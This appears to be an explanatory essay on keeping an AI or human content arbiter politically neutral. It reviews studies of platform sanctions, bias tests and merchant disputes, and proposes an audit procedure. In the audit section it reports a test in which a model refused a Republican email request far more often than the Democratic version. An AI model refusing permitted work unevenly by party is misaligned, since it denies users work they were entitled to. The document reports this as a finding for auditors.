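Suppose an arbiter checks 1,000 posts from each of two camps for false claims about how to vote. The first camp has posted 40 false claims and the second 10. The arbiter penalises them all, and the first camp complains. If the arbiter gives in and promises to penalise 10 posts from each camp, it has to excuse 30 violations. The first camp also loses any reason to stop, because if it posts 80 false claims next month, the arbiter will still penalise only 10. Penalising 40 posts from each camp would be worse, since 30 of the second camp's posts would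 contain no false claim. An arbiter that promises to apply the same tests to everyone should therefore not promise equal totals.

### Who gets suspended, and who gets corrected

While running for US vice-president, JD Vance attributed unequal treatment of conservatives on social media to political bias. Reason, a libertarian magazine, contrasted his claim with a study just published in *Nature*. Mosleh, who co-wrote the study, summarises it in *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024).

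The researchers sampled 9,000 Twitter accounts that had shared hashtags about the 2020 presidential election, half #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. They recorded the news each account shared in the month before the election. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

The two groups had also behaved differently. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, and by their ratings the Trump group had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites. Because fact-checkers may have political leanings, the researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people and found the same fourfold difference. Seven other datasets, covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023, showed similar associations between conservatism and sharing low-quality news.

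This doesn't prove Twitter was fair. Twitter could suspend people for many things besides sharing poor sources, so the two ratios may be similar by coincidence. Mosleh accepts that the study can't rule out bias, and says only that unequal suspensions are not evidence of it. The accounts were also unusually political, so the figures don't describe conservatives or liberals in general.

*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) looks at Community Notes, where a correction appears only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The study covers 218,382 notes proposed on English-language posts between January 2023 and June 2024. About 60% were on posts by Republicans. Of the 19,569 notes that raters found helpful, 70% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats.

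Proposed notes are little more than accusations. Contributors proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and only 13 reached helpful status. Across all posts, 10.4% of notes on Republican posts reached that status, compared with 6.8% of notes on Democratic posts. If Democrats had been flagging Republicans indiscriminately, we would expect notes on Republican posts to fail more often than notes on Democratic ones.

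Renault and colleagues also checked whether Republicans simply posted more. In a random sample of 474,394 posts, Democrats had written more than Republicans, although the Republican share rose considerably after Elon Musk bought the platform. The size of the gap depends on how the researchers identify someone's party, and two alternative methods gave ratios of 1.7 and 2.1. Misleading posts by Democrats may also have escaped notice more often, since people can only rate notes that someone has written. Still, the two studies together are strong evidence that much of the gap comes from what people posted.

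A different rule might penalise the other side more. Chang, Druckman and colleagues (2025), in *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, analysed how more than 13 million Twitter users shared messages by members of Congress. A standard classifier rated the messages that liberals shared as more toxic. A rule against toxic language might therefore penalise liberals more often, while a rule against unreliable sources might penalise conservatives more often. Whoever chooses the rules can influence which side is penalised more, even if enforcement is perfect.

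### Pressure through accusations of bias

An accusation of bias is easy to make and can change an arbiter's behaviour even if it is false. X and Meta both replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users, and Renault and colleagues attribute this to claims that fact-checkers were biased against Republicans. But the new system also flags Republicans more often, so anyone who treats this difference as proof of bias can now make the same complaint about the users.

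AI companies face similar pressure. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic publicised its political neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up a campaign against "woke AI". A developer that fears losing government business has a reason to choose a test on which its models look balanced, though the report doesn't show that Anthropic made its models more lenient towards anyone.

An arbiter should investigate accusations without letting them determine the result. It can examine every example a group submits, but it should keep those examples separate from the random sample it uses to measure bias, because a group with thousands of sanctioned posts can almost always find 20 outrageous mistakes.

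### How a neutral rule can silence a minority

A rule can still do harm when the arbiter enforces it evenly. *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a platform removes toxic posts, whatever their politics, and still drives away civil members of an ideological minority. Readers in the model dislike both toxic posts and posts from the other side, including polite ones.

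To see how this happens in a simplified case, suppose 70% of readers belong to the majority, and half of all readers react to a post, with kindness if the author is on their side and hostility if not. A polite post by a minority author reaches 100 readers and gets 15 kind reactions and 35 hostile ones. The platform then removes toxic posts, which leaves more attention for the others, and the same post reaches 200 readers. It now gets 30 kind reactions and 70 hostile ones, so the surplus of hostile reactions doubles from 20 to 40. For a majority author, the surplus of kind reactions doubles instead. Some minority authors stop posting, and majority authors post more.

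In Bao and Liu's full model, this effect requires strong hostility between the groups and a large difference in their size. Everyone benefits from seeing less toxicity, but minority readers find fewer posts they agree with. The result shows that the effect is possible, but not how common it is on real platforms.

Counting sanctions would not reveal this harm, because the arbiter never sanctioned the people who left. An arbiter should also track whether law-abiding members of each group keep taking part. If they stop, relaxing the toxicity rule is probably the wrong remedy. The platform could instead show posts mainly to sympathetic readers, although in the model this narrows the minority's audience and can revive toxicity within each group.

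Bao and Liu also warn that a majority may report polite posts as toxic because it dislikes the opinions in them. An arbiter that removes the most-reported posts would then enforce the majority's preferences.

### False balance

False balance means presenting two positions as equally well supported when the evidence clearly favours one. An arbiter may do this to avoid looking partisan, and a party can exploit that by taking a more extreme position.

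Suppose audited accounts show that a new road cost $10 million. One campaign gives that figure and another says $30 million. If the arbiter reports that estimates vary and that the truth may lie in between, readers will think of something like $20 million. The second campaign can then move the midpoint to $30 million by raising its figure to $50 million.

Whether the road was worth building depends partly on how much a shorter journey is worth compared with a quieter village. The accounts can't show that, so a neutral arbiter should set out both views. But it shouldn't let a party treat the factual question as a matter of opinion.

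*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, makes a similar distinction. It asks Claude to offer multiple perspectives "where there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus", but to be factually accurate even on politically sensitive topics. It also asks Claude to be even-handed, use neutral terms, avoid volunteering political opinions, and make the best case for most viewpoints on request. Companies that build on Claude can change some of these defaults, for example to get one-sided material for debate practice, so anyone who uses Claude as an arbiter should check that the defaults are still in place.

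The condition about consensus is sensible, but it gives a party a reason to make a settled question look open, perhaps by commissioning a report from a friendly expert. The arbiter can guard against this by giving most weight to evidence that predates the dispute, and by forming its own view of the facts before reading the parties' accounts.

### What even-handedness tests measure

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides, such as one for an essay defending Republican healthcare policy and one for an essay defending the Democrats'. The test contains 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. Another model grades each pair of answers on three criteria:

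- whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence (even-handedness),
- whether they acknowledge the other side's arguments, and
- whether the model refused either request.

On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers and agreed with an alternative grader, GPT-5, on 92% of pairs of answers, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Agreement between models is only partly reassuring, because they may overlook the same things. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

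Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave all three Claude 5.5 models a score of 99%, but the site found no number of prompt pairs, grader or margin of error for that figure. The site, which is machine-run, tested two of the models on 36 pairs of its own. Its two graders passed between 34 and 36 pairs for each model, but 36 pairs are too few to confirm or contradict the 99%.

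The test has a more basic limitation for an arbiter, because it rewards similar answers whether or not the evidence is similar. Suppose a user asks a model to argue that the road cost $10 million and then that it cost $50 million. An honest model would use the accounts to support the first claim and correct the second. By the stated criterion, those two answers should score low for even-handedness, and a model that invented evidence for the $50 million figure would score higher. This may matter little for the contested policy questions that make up much of Anthropic's test, but most disputes before an arbiter depend partly on facts.

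Anthropic acknowledges that its test mainly covers American politics, evaluates one answer at a time, and might give different results with other measures. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* uses prompts meant to resemble real conversations, but leaves out web search, where a model could favour one side through its choice of sources.

An arbiter therefore needs a second test of disputes with known answers. In one set, each camp should be right in 50 cases out of 100. In another, the first camp should be right in 80, and in a third, the second camp should be right in 80. A model that evens out its rulings could do well on the first set, but it would make many mistakes on the other two, nearly all of them against the camp that was usually right.

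### When one party has more power

Equal rules can also favour a stronger party that knows how to use them. Review platforms let merchants report malicious reviews, which protects them from people who lie about a business. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a merchant can also use this rule against an ordinary bad review and support the complaint with a detailed account. The customer usually knows less about the rules and has little evidence to add, so the platform may treat an honest review as improper.

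Li and colleagues studied what sways the people who judge these disputes. They took 100 real disputes from Dianping, a Chinese review platform, and made altered copies, most of which added a single feature to either the merchant's or the customer's statement, such as the sentence "This is the platform's rule". Fifty people judged 70 disputes each, and half of the people also saw advice they believed came from an AI.

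In the original disputes, the people without advice leaned slightly towards merchants, but not significantly. Five features moved them further towards the merchant: appeals to the rules, threats, talk of compensation, technical language and extra length. The first three helped the merchant even when they were in the customer's statement. In interviews, participants described a merchant's offer of compensation as sincere and a customer's request for a discount as unreasonable. They saw a merchant's threat as official and a customer's as an outburst.

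The advice weakened four of these biases, and the bias from technical language was no longer statistically significant. Support for customers in disputes that contained a threat was 12 percentage points higher with the advice than without it. But the advice strengthened the effect of appeals to the rules, and it introduced a bias towards merchants when a statement contained a link, although the links led nowhere. One participant assumed that the AI had already checked the links.

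The researchers wrote the supposed AI advice themselves, based on the reasons Dianping's volunteer judges gave for their decisions. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to advice they attribute to an AI. A real model's advice might be less accurate or share the volunteers' biases. The experiment also had few participants, all from China.

Even so, an arbiter can easily guard against both effects that the advice made worse. It should look up every rule and link that a party cites and tell the human reviewer whether it has confirmed each one. Li and colleagues also suggest calling the parties "Subject A" and "Subject B" and putting both statements into the same format. They haven't tested this, and a reviewer will usually be able to tell who the parties are from the details in their statements.

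The arbiter should sometimes account for the difference in power by asking each side for what it can reasonably be expected to have. A restaurant that says a reviewer never ate there can search its bookings and payments, while the customer may have thrown away the receipt. The arbiter should require a merchant that reports a review as malicious to identify the false statement and supply the records it holds. The customer should get a plain explanation of the complaint and a short form for replying.

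### The neutrality audit

An arbiter should undergo audits on a fixed schedule and keep enforcing the rule in the meantime. Otherwise, a group could suspend enforcement before an election just by complaining. An outside auditor chosen by both sides should run each audit in five steps.

#### Swap the parties

The auditor applies the identity swap used in single cases to a batch of past decisions. Swapping names can change whether a claim is true, since "The senator was convicted of fraud" may be true of one senator and false of another. For factual claims, the auditor should therefore change only who posted the claim, while for rules about insults or threats, it can also swap the targets.

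Each version needs several runs because a model's answers vary. The Stochastic Parrot tested one email-writing request this way and found that GPT-6 Luna refused the Republican version in seven of ten attempts and the Democratic version in one. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, but a single attempt at each could have shown no difference, or even the reverse.

In disputes between merchants and customers, the auditor can also use Li and colleagues' method by adding the same sentence to one side's statement and then to the other's. If adding "This is the platform's rule" helps only the merchant, the arbiter is responding to the speaker's status.

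#### Hide affiliation

The auditor next removes names, party labels and profile pictures, has the arbiter decide the cases again, and compares the new decisions with the originals. If the changes mostly favour one camp, affiliation was influencing the arbiter. This step can miss a bias triggered by a camp's slang or usual topics, so it can't replace the other steps.

#### Compare error rates

The auditor then picks random posts from both camps, including ones the arbiter did not act on. A panel with equal numbers from each camp decides which posts broke the rule, without seeing who wrote them or what the arbiter did. The table shows what a fair arbiter's results might look like for two camps, North and South.

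| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Posts that broke the rule | 800 | 200 |
| Of these, sanctioned | 720 (90%) | 180 (90%) |
| Honest posts sanctioned | 92 (1%) | 98 (1%) |
| All sanctions | 812 | 278 |

The arbiter catches the same share of violations in both camps and wrongly sanctions the same share of honest posts. North can still complain that it received almost three times as many sanctions, and South can complain that 35% of the sanctions against it were mistakes, compared with 11% for North. Both figures are correct, but they aren't evidence of bias, since the camps differ on them only because South committed fewer violations.

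If the arbiter instead sanctioned 3% of North's honest posts, North's total would rise to 996. Nobody could tell from the totals that the arbiter had become unfair, because North could just as well have committed more violations. To detect the change, the panel would need to review about 1,000 honest posts from each camp. It should then find around 30 wrongful sanctions for North and 10 for South. With only 100 posts from each camp, it would expect three and one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

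#### Let a mixed panel judge the rule

Equal error rates show that the arbiter applies the rule evenly, but the rule itself may still be slanted. A second panel, also drawn equally from both camps, should read the rule and its stated purpose before seeing any figures on who gets sanctioned. It should consider whether the rule covers harmless conduct, and whether it leaves out conduct that does the same harm as the conduct it prohibits.

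#### Publish the reasons

The auditor should publish the error rates with their margins of error, the panels' reasoning and a selection of anonymised cases, including some that the arbiter got wrong. It should also announce beforehand how large a difference in error rates would require action. If it waits until the results are in, each camp will argue for the threshold that suits it.

### When the audit should change the rule

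If swapping or hiding identities changes the decisions, or if the error rates clearly differ, the fault usually lies in how the arbiter applies the rule. It should correct the model or its instructions, review recent sanctions against the disadvantaged camp, and leave the rule unchanged. But if a rule is so vague that even careful human judges apply it differently to each camp, it needs clearer wording.

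The rule should stay if the error rates match and most panel members from both camps accept it, however uneven the sanction totals are. The arbiter can give the more heavily sanctioned camp clearer warnings and examples if the other camp gets them too.

The rule should change if the panel finds that it misses its purpose in a way that burdens one side. For example, a social network might penalise links to unreliable news sites to limit false claims. If one camp spreads such claims mostly through links and the other mostly through pictures with text, the arbiter could enforce the rule perfectly and still sanction mainly the first camp. It should extend the rule to pictures, starting with future posts, so that the same false claim brings the same penalty in either form. The number of sanctions may still differ between the camps, but the arbiter shouldn't keep adjusting the rule to make the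 totals match, because a system designed to equalise results can widen the gap once people adapt to it.

The panel may also split along party lines, with one camp calling the rule essential and the other calling it censorship. A narrow majority would then mostly reflect who turned up. The arbiter could keep enforcing the part that most members of both camps accept, such as the ban on false voting dates, and refer the rest to whoever makes the community's rules. Until they decide, the arbiter should apply the existing rule to both camps as written, because suspending it would give one side what it wanted for refusing to agree.
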